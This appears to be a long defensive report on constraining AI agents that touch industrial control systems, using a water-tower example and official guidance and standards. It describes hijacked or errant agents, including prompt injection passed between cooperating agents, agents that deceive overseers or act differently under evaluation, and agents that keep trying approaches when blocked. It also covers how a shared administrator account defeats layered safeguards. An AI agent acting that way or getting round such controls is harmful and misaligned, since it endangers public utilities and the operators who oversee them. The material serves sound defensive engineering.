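Just-in-time access limits how long an account holds a privilege, granting it when needed and removing it soon afterwards. CISA notes that operators often use this to confine suppliers' remote connections to agreed maintenance windows. It warns that if access isn't granted promptly, staff will find unofficial ways round it and safety may suffer. ASD's ACSC wants agents' long-lived keys replaced by credentials that expire when the job ends, and wants systems to check permission at every request. In one of its scenarios, a customer-support agent checks its permissions only when it starts. An attacker later takes over a component it uses, and the agent keeps performing sensitive account functions based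 on the old check.

An agent that adjusts the set point every evening might have access for ten minutes a day. A thief could not use its key outside those ten minutes, but a hijacked agent could still send a harmful value during them, as part of its normal work.

The utility can also limit which of a controller's data points, such as the set point or the alarm threshold, the agent may change. Lampe and Gold (2025) note in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation* that a data point may be both readable and writable by default. They advise engineers to make it read-only if nobody needs to write to it over the network. Engineers should also rank data points by the harm that manipulation could cause, so that security staff with limited money know which to watch most closely.

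The scheduling agent might then read the level and the pump's status but write only the night-time set point. Denying it write access to the alarm threshold is important because an agent that could change both settings might overfill the tower and silence the warning.

Old controllers often cannot enforce such distinctions. CISA recommends protecting them with compensating controls, such as broad roles, network segmentation and physical safeguards. It also recommends requiring a second proof of identity for changes to a critical controller's program, and notes that plants commonly use physical access for this. An agent on the office network cannot pass that check because someone has to be standing at the equipment.

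ASD's ACSC also suggests dividing work among agents with separate roles, such as a "Reader" that gathers information and an "Actuator" that carries out actions. The agent that reads email from strangers then has no permission to write to the plant's control systems. But the Reader still passes its results to the Actuator, and those results could contain a malicious instruction. ASD's ACSC wants strict controls on these handoffs. A single number in a fixed format would leave far less room for such an instruction than a paragraph of text.

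### Limits on commands

Besides keeping an agent's set points within a permitted range, a broker can limit how fast a value changes and how much it changes in total. Without a limit on the total, an agent could reach an extreme value through a series of small, permitted steps.

Command limits reduce the harm a bad command can do and give people time to respond. For example, suppose a tank has straight sides and a base of 50 square metres. After a wrong command, water flows in 20 cubic metres an hour faster than it flows out, so the level rises by 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4 metres an hour. A safety trip, which shuts off the inflow automatically, is one metre above the starting level, so the water reaches it after 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 hours.

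Suppose a command limit halves the greatest possible imbalance, to 10 cubic metres an hour. The level then rises by 0.2 metres an hour and reaches the trip after 5 hours. If a technician needs two hours to reach the site, the operators have three hours to notice the problem and send someone, compared with half an hour before.

Halving the imbalance doubles the available time in any process that fills or heats at a steady rate, but the benefit depends on how fast the process is. One that would have reached its limit in two seconds would take four, which is still too little time for a person to respond.

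Fixed ranges also do not account for current conditions, so a set point that is safe on most days may be unsafe while one pump is out for repair. CISA's zero trust guide describes specification-based detection, in which engineers define a system's valid behaviour, including its known failure states. CISA compares this to designing simple safety systems. A broker could use the same kind of definition to reject commands. CISA advises security staff to work with operators on these rules, because otherwise the rules produce too many false alarms.

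The limits have to be set where the agent cannot change them. ASD's ACSC says agents should not be able to change their own privileges or override their constraints. The plant also needs a safe response when the broker rejects a command, such as keeping the last good set point or returning to a fixed schedule. In its AI guidance, CISA asks owners to define in advance the thresholds at which a plant goes back to conventional automation or manual control.

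### Safety instrumented systems and interlocks

The trip in the tank example might belong to a safety instrumented system (SIS) with its own level sensor, logic and means of stopping the pump. The SIS acts on the water level, regardless of who sent the command or why. A hardwired interlock is simpler. For example, a float switch can cut the pump's power when the water lifts it, and because the switch contains no software, no network message can change its limit.

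An SIS often contains software, so its protection against an agent depends on whether anything on the network can alter its program or settings. Malware called Triton has already targeted a safety system. CISA recommends microsegmentation to keep safety systems apart from control systems. It also says that if an owner finds an intruder on a safety network, shutting down the plant can limit the harm to financial loss.

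Safety engineers rarely rely on one barrier. *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks* (Wright, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes layers of protection analysis, a common way of judging several barriers together. The engineer estimates how often a dangerous event begins, then multiplies that frequency by each barrier's chance of failing when needed. If the resulting frequency is too high, the engineer adds a barrier or makes the event less likely. The multiplication is valid only if the barriers are independent.

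An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose a broker and a software-based trip each fail 1 time in 10, for unrelated reasons. They fail together 1 time in 100 (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Now suppose one administrator account can change the settings of both, and misuse of this account defeats both in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, they still fail together by chance 1 time in 100. The total probability that both fail is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0595, or about 6 in 100.

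A more reliable trip would hardly help. Even if it failed only 1 time in 100, the two barriers would still fail together about 5 times in 100, almost entirely because of the shared account. Giving each barrier its own administrator would bring the rate of joint failure back to 1 in 100, even with the original trip, provided the barriers shared no other weakness.

The 5% is invented, and a real plant would struggle to estimate it. Chance is also a poor model of an attacker, because an attacker can look for the account that defeats both barriers. Wright and colleagues found that analysts often discard scenarios that need several independent failures because these seem too unlikely. All six methods they reviewed assume that safety controls work and that nobody can alter them, although one emphasises malicious attackers. Wright and colleagues recommend combining physical and digital safeguards,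 and checking whether an attacker could reach a safeguard through any flow of information. The utility could also check whether each agent's account, or any account the agent can reset, can change both the command limit and the trip.

Even an independent SIS covers only the hazards its designers considered. A high-level trip prevents an overflow, but it does nothing if the scheduling agent requests too little water and the tower runs low. An agent that repeatedly drives the process to its limit also keeps stopping the pump, even though the trip prevents an overflow each time.

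### Cyber-informed engineering

The float switch is an example of cyber-informed engineering, in which engineers choose physical designs that limit the damage from false commands or readings. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)* contrasts it with cybersecurity, which defends the digital layer. Engineered controls act on the physical process and on the algorithms that run it, so they can still limit the damage after an attacker has defeated the digital defences.

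The analysis starts from the outcomes that the owner cannot accept. Lampe and Gold, who work at the laboratory, relate the quantity that could become dangerous to how far the equipment can push it and how strong its containment is. For the tank, these are the water level, the pump's capacity, and the walls and overflow pipe. Engineers can change the equipment's capacity or the containment without knowing how an attack would happen.

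Lampe and Gold group engineered controls into three types:

- Direct replacement removes digital logic from part of the control loop. The utility could fit a valve that a float closes mechanically as the tank fills.
- Redundancy combines a physical mechanism with the digital one. The pump might run only when both the PLC and a float switch allow it.
- A boundary mechanism adds a physical check behind a digital limit, as a relief valve does when pressure rises too high.

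A smaller pump could have the same effect as the command limit in the tank example. If it cut the greatest possible imbalance from 20 to 10 cubic metres an hour, the operators would again have 5 hours, and no software change could shorten that time. But the utility would also refill the tank more slowly after a fire or a burst main. A software limit is easier to relax in an emergency, whether or not relaxing it is justified.

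Lampe and Gold discuss a similar choice for the electronic drives that control motor speed. Technicians configure many newer drives through software, so someone who gained access through a maintenance contract could change the settings. A plant that can accept the loss of features or efficiency may be able to use a drive with physical switches, or a simpler motor starter. The switches are not foolproof, but changing them requires physical access.

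This approach suits AI agents because it does not depend on detecting an attack or understanding a model's behaviour. The float switch works the same whether the bad command came from a hijacked agent, a malfunctioning agent or an intruder. But the approach is hard to scale. Lampe and Gold acknowledge that engineers often have to design such controls for one specific situation, whereas a network rule can cover hundreds of devices. The argument for these controls is based more on engineering logic than on measured results, and it comes largely from the laboratory that develops the method.

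Idaho National Laboratory also argues for limiting critical functions' exposure to digital networks, since owners cannot assume that they can protect those functions there. This would mean asking whether an agent needs to change the set point at all before deciding how to limit the change.

### Human approval

A company can also require a person to approve an agent's command before it takes effect. CISA advises owners to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, and the Australian Signals Directorate wants human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. The person may know something the agent doesn't, for example that a contractor will be working inside a tank tomorrow.

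The usefulness of approval depends partly on how fast the process moves. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". In the tank example, an operator has hours to consider a request, so a ten-minute delay does no harm. A controller that has to respond within milliseconds cannot wait for approval, so people have to set the limits beforehand and automatic protection has to enforce them.

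Operators also have limited attention. CISA says that false alarms from AI add to operators' mental load, distract them and may lead to further errors. Approval requests could have a similar effect. Suppose an agent makes 20 requests a day and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. An operator would see a harmful request about once every 50 days, after approving about 1,000 sound ones, and might by then be approving them by reflex. CISA recommends comparing an AI system's false alarms with the number of real problems it finds. The guidance has no figures on how often operators catch a bad request, so nobody should assume this barrier has a low failure rate without testing it.

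Automation can also erode the skills operators need to review an agent's proposals. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the ability to run equipment manually, or may miss a safety problem because the AI missed it. An operator who has not set pumping levels by hand for two years is less able to judge an agent's proposal. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. Lampe and Gold recommend written procedures and regular drills for local manual operation, so that staff can keep the process running without the network.

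The approver also needs evidence other than the agent's own summary of its request. ASD's ACSC advises checking the critical parts of an agent's output against several sources.

Supporters of human approval can reply that most of these problems come from asking for it too often. ASD's ACSC recommends sorting actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring approval where an error would have serious consequences. The designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions these are. The utility might let the scheduling agent move the set point within a narrow band enforced by a broker. A larger change would need an operator's approval. The agent would be unable to change the controller's program or the trip, which would remain subject to the plant's management-of-change process.

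For actions of moderate importance, ASD's ACSC suggests approval by several agents instead of a person. This would reduce the number of requests that reach operators, but the calculation for shared accounts applies here too. Agents that use the same model or read the same poisoned document may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent agents.

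Requiring approval for only a few consequential commands works well against fatigue, because an operator can properly examine two requests a week. It also solves the problem of slow human decisions where the plant can safely wait. It does less to maintain operators' skill and may even weaken it, because operators who make fewer decisions get less practice, which CISA counts among the benefits of keeping them involved. The drills therefore become more important. A command classed as routine can also turn out to be dangerous in circumstances nobody foresaw, so the command limits and the independent trip still have to work when no one has been asked for approval.

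## Standards and official guidance: what they require of an AI agent

Nearly all the controls in the last two sections are recommendations, which a water utility can adopt, adapt or ignore unless a law, regulator or contract requires otherwise. Existing binding rules contain little about AI agents, and the official documents that cover agents in detail are voluntary.

### Risk assessment under ISA/IEC 62443

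The International Society of Automation (ISA) is the main developer of the standards series that defines zones and conduits, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes it internationally. According to ISASecure, which certifies products against the series, the drafting committee first considered using IT standards but soon found that they could not ensure a control system's safety and reliability.

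Different parts of the series address different people. Part 2-1 covers the owner's security programme, part 3-3 sets technical requirements for a whole control system, and part 4-1 covers how suppliers develop products. The risk assessment is in part 3-2, which IEC summarises as dividing a system into zones and conduits, assessing each one and giving it a target security level. For the water tower, the work would run roughly as follows:

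1. The utility defines the system it is assessing, including the PLC, the SCADA servers, the historian and every outside connection.
2. Staff estimate the worst that could happen if the protections failed, such as an empty tower during a fire.
3. They group the equipment into zones and list the conduits between them.
4. Where the risk is more than the utility will tolerate, they examine threats, weaknesses, likelihood and consequences in detail.
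5. They set a target level for each zone and conduit, and add protections until the remaining risk is tolerable.
6. The managers who answer for the plant approve the result.

A scheduling agent belongs in this assessment twice, as a user of the conduit into the plant and as a possible source of harm. A utility that listed it only as office software would not assess the harm it could cause.

Part 3-3 groups its technical requirements under seven foundational requirements. None of them depends on whether the user is a person, so they extend to an agent fairly easily:

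| Foundational requirement | What it covers | Applied to the scheduling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | Establishing who or what is connecting | The agent has its own account |
| Use control | Enforcing the permissions of each user | The agent can write the night-time set point and nothing else |
| System integrity | Preventing unauthorised changes to software and messages | The plant rejects altered or malformed requests |
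| Data confidentiality | Preventing disclosure of information | The agent cannot read the plant's network diagrams |
| Restricted data flow | Dividing the system into zones and conduits | The agent's requests have one path into the plant |
| Timely response to events | Recording and reporting violations | Staff can see each change the agent made |
| Resource availability | Keeping the system running under overload | A flood of requests from the agent does not slow the PLC |

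*The Case for ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 as a Minimum* (2024), a white paper on ready-made industrial components, explains that a level 2 component must distinguish between individual users, "human or non-human", which comes close to naming agents. Equipment that meets this requirement can distinguish one agent from another and from the operator on duty, provided the utility has given them separate accounts.

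### Four levels of attacker

The security levels describe the kind of violation a system should withstand:

| Level | Violation | Means | Resources | Skill | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

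An owner chooses a target level for each zone and then looks for products that can meet it. The target can differ between the seven requirements. The tower might need level 3 for restricted data flow but only level 1 for confidentiality, since a thief gains little from knowing the water level.

IEC (2013) published part 3-3 long before companies had AI agents, so applying its levels to them is an inference. In the definitions, skill, resources and motivation rise together. This is often true of human attackers, because someone who has learned to manipulate a turbine's controls has usually had the time, the money and a reason to do so. But an AI agent can have the skill without the resources or motivation.

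An errant agent that is only trying to finish its task may still act much like a level 3 attacker, because it may know industrial protocols well and try one approach after another when something blocks it. Its lack of hostile motivation suggests level 1, the level for an employee who presses the wrong button, but a utility that planned for level 1 would be unprepared for this behavior.

An unskilled intruder with a skilled agent raises a similar problem. OT's obscurity has long given it some protection, because attacking it took expertise and effort that discouraged many hackers. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports experts' view that AI is dramatically lowering that barrier. The first expert it names works for a company that sells security services, and none of the experts discusses the standard's levels. If they are right, though,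 someone with a small budget, general computer skills and little determination now has access to the skill that defines level 3.

Defenders of the levels can reply that a level is, in practice, a label for a set of controls. Software that checks a digital signature works the same way whatever the sender's motive. Part 3-2 also requires the owner to consider consequences, and the owner can choose a level according to the most demanding attribute. This seems right, and it suggests a workable rule, which is to base the target level on what the agent can do and reach, regardless of its motives. However, this rule would push many zones towards level 3, which old equipment often cannot meet. Reducing what the agent can reach will usually be easier.

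Hijacking exposes a different weakness, which a higher security level does not fix. The levels rate how hard it is to violate a system's security, but a hijacked agent that already has permission to change the set point can do so without violating it.

Even people close to ISA differ on how far the series covers AI. Scott Reynolds, a past president, told Food Engineering that owners who follow it "should have little risk from embedded AI". That is plausible for AI inside a device that can communicate only with neighbouring devices, but less so for an office agent that the owner has deliberately allowed to send commands. *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, a position paper that ISA (2025) announced in November, recommends the same series but describes AI as "immature and poorly understood", without an established assurance regime or clear standards. The series can limit what an AI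 system's connections allow it to do, but nobody can yet certify how the system will behave.

The series is changing unevenly. ISA replaced the 2010 version of part 2-1 in 2024 and added a maturity model. Automation World's *ISA Releases New Cybersecurity Guidance for Industrial Control Systems Protection* (2025) describes a further technical report, on protecting systems throughout their life. In the same month IEC (2025) issued guidance on the industrial internet of things. That guidance lapses automatically after four years. IEC also noted that its drafting committee was revising parts of the series for emerging technologies. The note gives internet-connected industrial devices as its example and does not mention agents.

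### What NIST SP 800-82 adds

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* matches security controls to the damage a failure could do. Its latest final version, revision 3 (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), includes an overlay that adapts NIST's general catalogue of controls to OT and sets out three baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. In NIST's usual definitions, losing a low-impact system would have a limited adverse effect, losing a moderate-impact system a serious one, and losing a high-impact system a severe or catastrophic one.

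Basing protection on consequences suits AI agents better than a scale of attackers. If an empty water tower would leave a hospital without water, the tower needs the high baseline whether the threat is a foreign intelligence service, a careless contractor or an agent acting in error. Engineers can use the baseline to decide how much protection the tower needs, and the ISA/IEC levels to help judge whether a particular barrier would hold.

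The guide does not bind private companies. US federal agencies must apply controls from the underlying catalogue to their own systems, but a private utility follows the guide by choice or because a contract requires it.

In its January 2026 call for comments, NIST proposed new or expanded guidance on AI, digital twins, 5G and several other technologies. It released the first public draft of revision 4 of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) on 21 September and took comments until 30 November. According to the announcement, the draft expands the coverage of water systems, cloud connections and several other subjects, and advises owners on protecting the functions that manage their systems. The announcement's list of changes does not mention AI. A short summary is weak evidence about the draft's details, but the omission suggests that AI was not a main theme. The advice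 on management functions could still matter, because an agent that administers servers or user accounts can disrupt a plant without interacting with a PLC.

### Binding rules in the United States

US law requires specific controls in some sectors but not others. The rules are strictest for the electricity grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, and a federal regulator approves them. They apply to the high-voltage grid and the larger power stations, but not to most local distribution. Owners sort their control systems by how badly a failure would affect the grid. They must maintain an electronic perimeter around the more important systems, permit only the traffic they can justify, and block everything else by default. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

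The perimeter rule applies to an agent's traffic as to any other. Rules written for people fit agents less well. Grid companies must check the identity and criminal history of anyone given electronic access to the more important systems, but no such check exists for an agent. Remote users must connect through an intermediate computer and use multi-factor authentication. But NERC's glossary has defined this kind of remote access as initiated by a person and has excluded communication between systems, so these requirements might not cover an agent that logs in on its own initiative.

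Its definition of a security incident poses a similar difficulty because it begins with "a malicious act or suspicious event". A mistake by a company's own agent is not malicious, and whether it is suspicious depends on who judges it. These are inferences from the wording, and a regulator could well reject them. A cautious grid company would route its agents through the intermediate computer and report their serious errors anyway.

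A US water utility has far fewer duties. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their operations, including their electronic and automated systems, and prepare an emergency plan. It does not require a DMZ, a broker or separate accounts. A utility that had assessed the risk could therefore let an office agent write directly to the tower's PLC and still comply with the Act.

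Even the federal government's own OT lacks a common mandatory baseline. Federal civilian agencies use more than 8,000 buildings with automated heating, power, access and water systems. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign for a baseline by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group. Its members include companies that sell OT security, so they would gain from such a rule. The rule would bind only the agencies, not utilities.

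### Binding rules in the European Union

The EU's NIS2 directive covers more sectors, including energy, drinking water, waste water and some manufacturing. Member states apply it through their own laws, mostly to medium-sized and large organisations. These organisations must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to their networks and systems. Senior managers must approve the measures, which include incident handling, business continuity, supply chain security and access control. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

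NIS2 sets no specific duties for AI agents, but its definition of an incident covers their mistakes. An incident is an event that compromises data or services, whether or not anyone intended it. If an agent mistakenly shut down pumping across a city, the utility would have to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, just as it would after an attack. National regulators and, in the end, the courts decide how much protection is "proportionate" for an agent.

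The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws written specifically about AI. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, design it to keep logs and allow human oversight, and ensure it is accurate and secure. An organisation that uses one must keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it.

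These duties have been postponed and do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), in The National Law Review, reports that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, including those in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

It is uncertain whether they would ever cover the scheduling agent. The Act's 2024 text gives a system for monitoring water pressure as an example of a safety component. The scheduling agent has a commercial purpose, shifting pumping to cheaper hours, and its owner could argue that the high-level trip performs the safety function. A regulator could answer that a low water tower leaves firefighters without water. The office agent that resets passwords is almost certainly outside the category, although it could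 open the credential route.

The Act does discourage companies from putting a general-purpose AI system to a high-risk use, because the company then legally becomes the system's provider and takes on a provider's heavier duties. A utility that asked its AI office assistant to monitor water pressure could become a provider in this way.

Voluntary standards can also gain legal weight in Europe. *EN IEC 62443-4-1:2018/prAA:2026* (2026) is a draft amendment that aligns the standard for product development with the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. When the EU formally recognises a standard for this purpose, regulators presume that a manufacturer who follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. But the product development standard applies only to those who develop and maintain products, so it would not govern how a utility sets up an agent.

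### The December 2025 principles

CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners wrote the most detailed official advice on AI in industrial control. The advice includes AI agents in its scope and sets out four principles: owners should understand AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance for it, and build in oversight and failsafes.

The second principle applies before anyone designs a connection. CISA tells owners to ask whether an established technology would meet the need before choosing a newer, more complex one. In its fictional example, a company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and conditions such as rare false alarms and a cap on the network capacity used for data collection. A water utility doing the same exercise might find that a fixed timetable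 of cheap electricity hours would do most of the scheduling agent's job.

If the owner goes ahead, CISA prefers push-based or brokered flows, with no persistent inbound access to OT. The plant should send only the features or summaries the AI system needs, where possible through a one-way transfer and a staging area that staff can audit.

The exported data also needs protection. CISA considers engineering information, such as network diagrams, equipment lists and control logic, among the most valuable material for an attacker because it stays useful for years. An office agent with access to a complete archive of plant drawings could help an attacker prepare an intrusion even if the agent has no connection to the plant. Even short-lived measurements can persist in a model that a supplier has trained on them.

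CISA's advice on human involvement covers what comes back into the plant after data has left through push-based flows. It distinguishes passive systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which influence control directly. Recommendations from a passive system should go through the plant's existing change process. For active systems, CISA advises operators to "limit" control without a human in the loop, but doesn't ban it. It even considers AI that rewrites control logic while the plant is running, and there it calls for points at which a person must step in, such as when a value crosses a safety threshold or a separate sensor gives a conflicting reading.

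The plant must also be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. CISA wants staff to add the AI's possible failures to their safety procedures and incident plans. A fallback is useless if the owner cannot turn the AI off. CISA advises owners to negotiate supplier contracts that let them disable AI features, and to ask whether a product can work without a constant internet connection. It also wants suppliers to tell customers when they discover that their AI can give improper advice.

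The guidance's firmest judgement is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. This also covers most current agents, since they run on language models. It does not rule out all AI near safety functions, because the guidance also lists small predictive models that help a controller hold a safe state.

Much depends on what counts as a safety decision. Deciding when to trip the pump is clearly one. Choosing a night-time set point is also one if the reserve for firefighting depends on it, even though it looks like a question of cost. CISA does not say what evidence would overcome "almost certainly", and a supplier would currently struggle to produce any that carried official weight. It notes that international AI standards mostly address IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

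### The May 2026 guidance on agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is specifically about agents, mainly those built on language models. ASD's ACSC and its partners sort the risks into five classes, which have fairly direct counterparts in a water utility:

- **Privilege.** An agent has more access than its job requires, like a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings. In the utility, an agent that only needs to read the historian might also be able to write set points.
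- **Design and configuration.** Poor choices at installation leave openings, such as weak separation between agents or an out-of-date list of permitted actions. A compromised billing agent might then reach the agent that plans pumping.
- **Behaviour.** The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, deceives its overseers or obeys an attacker. It may also behave differently when it is under evaluation, so good test results are less reassuring than they look.
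- **Structure.** Faults spread through connected agents and tools. In one scenario, agents keep handing each other vague tasks until they strain the system's resources, then accept one another's invented results as true. A utility could lose a server it needs and receive a false demand forecast in the same incident.
- **Accountability.** So many agents contribute to a decision that nobody can establish which one caused the error. Engineers might restart the plant without knowing whether the fault will recur.

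The main recommendation is that organisations use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. ASD's ACSC also suggests considering whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since abolishing it may be safer than automating it. An organisation that uses an agent should expand the agent's autonomy in stages, take autonomy away after failures, and make the agent stop and consult a person when it is uncertain. It should also have a mechanism to prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from drifting into riskier activities.

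When an agent's mistakes can have physical consequences, judging whether it is "low-risk" is harder than office staff may realize. For example, an agent that orders supplies could miss an order for treatment chemicals. Assessors using the agencies' criteria of impact, likelihood and reversibility would catch this risk only if they included someone who knows the plant.

The guidance is not fully consistent with its advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks. It opens by noting that agents increasingly support "mission-critical capabilities" in infrastructure and defence, and it later recommends human approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions. Organisations that kept agents to low-risk tasks would have no such actions to approve. The agencies probably expect some organisations to go further than they advise and want them to take precautions when they do.

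The two documents also leave a gap. The May guidance covers agents in IT environments and refers readers to the December principles for governance in OT. The December principles mainly cover AI that an owner brings into OT, although they list some uses on business networks. An office agent that nobody has connected to the plant, but whose account could reset an operator's password, fits neither description well. An IT team could follow the May guidance carefully without ever asking which physical processes depend on the servers its agent can switch off.

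Newer advice addresses what to do after an agent has failed. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency listed ten practices in October for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents. These practices are also voluntary.

### The case for agents in the control loop

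Some companies want to use AI for much more than low-risk tasks. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), Lee describes chief executives, boards and investors pushing for AI adoption to raise productivity and cut costs. In their favour, ISA notes that engineers have applied AI techniques such as fuzzy logic and neural networks to control systems since the 1980s, and that AI already uses sensor data to optimise some processes in real time.

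Supporters can reasonably argue from this that an agent should be allowed to act on its own. Control loops have always run without human approval of each action, and a person who must confirm every adjustment to a battery farm adds delay but little judgement. If independent limits keep the equipment within a safe range, an agent could look for savings inside that range at little risk. Refusing to let it act also wastes energy and means that faults overworked staff miss go unnoticed.

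The agencies do not reject this argument outright, but they make the owner show that AI is the best tool, keep a person involved in active control, provide a fallback and keep language models away from safety decisions. CISA also counters the point about speed by warning that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT, and that this matters more when the AI takes part in control.

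The agencies' argument about speed seems stronger. Conventional control software already handles the fastest processes, and agents are more useful for slower decisions that draw on many kinds of information, such as planning tomorrow's pumping around a holiday and a broken pump. A person usually has time to check those decisions.

The argument that some operators face too many decisions to review is harder to answer. A company with thousands of small solar sites, for example, may have staff with time to review any one decision but not all of them. Requiring approval for each would bring back the problem of approval by reflex. Letting an agent act within narrow, independently enforced limits could be safer in such cases, provided that one bad decision cannot affect every site at once. The official advice does not rule this out, but it does not specify how narrow the limits should be.

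Lee expects AI to bring real benefits but doubts that buyers are applying their usual engineering discipline. In his view, companies would not adopt these products so quickly if they were called anything other than AI. He asks what would happen if a supplier went bankrupt overnight, and whether staff could still run the plant by hand. He also worries that companies will not be able to find the cause of an accident in a more complex system they do not monitor. Dragos sells OT monitoring, one of his remedies, but the question about bankruptcy applies whatever an owner buys.

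### What binds and what names agents

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Does it name AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| ISA/IEC 62443 | Voluntary, unless a contract or law adopts it | By extension, through rules for non-human users |
| NIST SP 800-82, revision 3 | Guidance; revision 4 is a draft | By extension |
| NERC Critical Infrastructure Protection standards | Binding on the high-voltage grid | By extension; some rules assume a human user |
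| NIS2 | Binding through national law | By extension |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Covers AI systems, including agents with a high-risk use |
| December 2025 principles on AI in OT | Voluntary | Yes |
| May 2026 guidance on agentic AI | Voluntary | Yes |
| October 2026 practices for rogue agents | Voluntary | Yes |

The January 2026 connectivity principles and the April zero trust guide are also voluntary, and they apply to AI agents by extension. A regulator or a court could still treat any of this advice as a sign of what a careful company would have done, especially under a law such as NIS2 that requires "appropriate" measures without listing them all.

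### Expert agreement as evidence

These documents record what experienced people could agree on. Committees of engineers and suppliers negotiate the standards, and government agencies write the guidance with help from industry. BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks, Palo Alto Networks and Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to the December principles. Most of the named companies sell security products, so the principles were unlikely to recommend using fewer of them.

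Agreement between the documents is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because all six agencies behind the May guidance were already named on the December principles, either directly or through one of their centres. Their shared recommendation of human approval is therefore closer to a single opinion than to two independent findings.

Neither document reports a trial of its recommendations, and the percentages in the generator example are targets for an imaginary company. CISA calls it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions would be adequate for OT. ASD's ACSC writes that reliably validating the security of agents is "nearly impossible" because the results of current evaluations can change with minor differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions.

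Expert judgement still deserves weight, but more for some recommendations than for others. Engineers have decades of experience with network separation, independent trips and manual fallback, and security agencies see incidents that never become public. Advice on controls specific to agents, such as having several agents approve one another's actions, has no comparable record. An audit would not provide one, because an auditor can confirm that the utility requires an operator to approve large changes to the set point, but not how often the operator would catch a bad change.

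## Incidents in which IT failures affected physical operations

Past failures of ordinary IT are the closest thing to a track record for boundary controls. Six incidents between 2015 and 2025 have enough official or first-hand evidence to trace the effect from an office system, a login or a software update to a pipeline, a power line or an airport. Investigators reported no AI agent in any of them, though CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, thinks a language model probably wrote part of one destructive script in the most recent incident.

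### Shutdowns without a hostile command

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor and supplies nearly half of the US East Coast's fuel. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on an office system. Criminals had encrypted the company's IT with ransomware, malware that locks files until the victim pays. The employee told the control room supervisor, who ordered a shutdown. Staff began it at about 5:55 and had stopped all 5,500 miles of pipeline by 6:10. This timeline comes from *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021), the chief executive's statement to a House committee a month later.

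As far as investigators could tell by then, no intruder had touched a pump or valve. The supervisor stopped the pipeline because nobody knew whether the malware had reached OT. In *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022), the record of a hearing in the same week, Blount says the company probably did not find out for days. The criminals had entered through an old remote-access account that was supposed to be out of use. It required a password but no second proof of identity, and the company's penetration tests had missed it.

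Stopping the pipeline took 15 minutes, but the full restart began only on the evening of 12 May, about five and a half days later. This delay came through the dependency route. Blount told the senators that the company spent the first week restoring the IT systems it needed to run the pipeline safely. In the meantime, employees read gauges in the field, kept the line under pressure and drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect it. Colonial can move more than 100 million gallons on a normal day, so the stoppage held back roughly 550 million gallons, less whatever staff moved by hand. Drivers along the East Coast panic-bought fuel, and many filling stations ran out. Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million for a decryption tool that worked imperfectly, and a month after the attack it was still restoring seven finance systems.

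Two controls worked well. Every employee had the authority to stop work, and staff had some local lines running manually within hours. But manual operation may have been fragile. According to the trade publication BIC Magazine, Blount admitted that most of the workers who knew how to run the pipeline by hand had retired or died.

In hindsight, the shutdown was probably unnecessary to protect the equipment, but it was reasonable because the supervisor had no quick way to confirm that the control network was clean. If the only link between the office and control networks had been a data diode that let data flow only out of the control network, the supervisor could have immediately ruled out a compromise through that link and perhaps kept the fuel moving, at least until the loss of IT services forced a stop.

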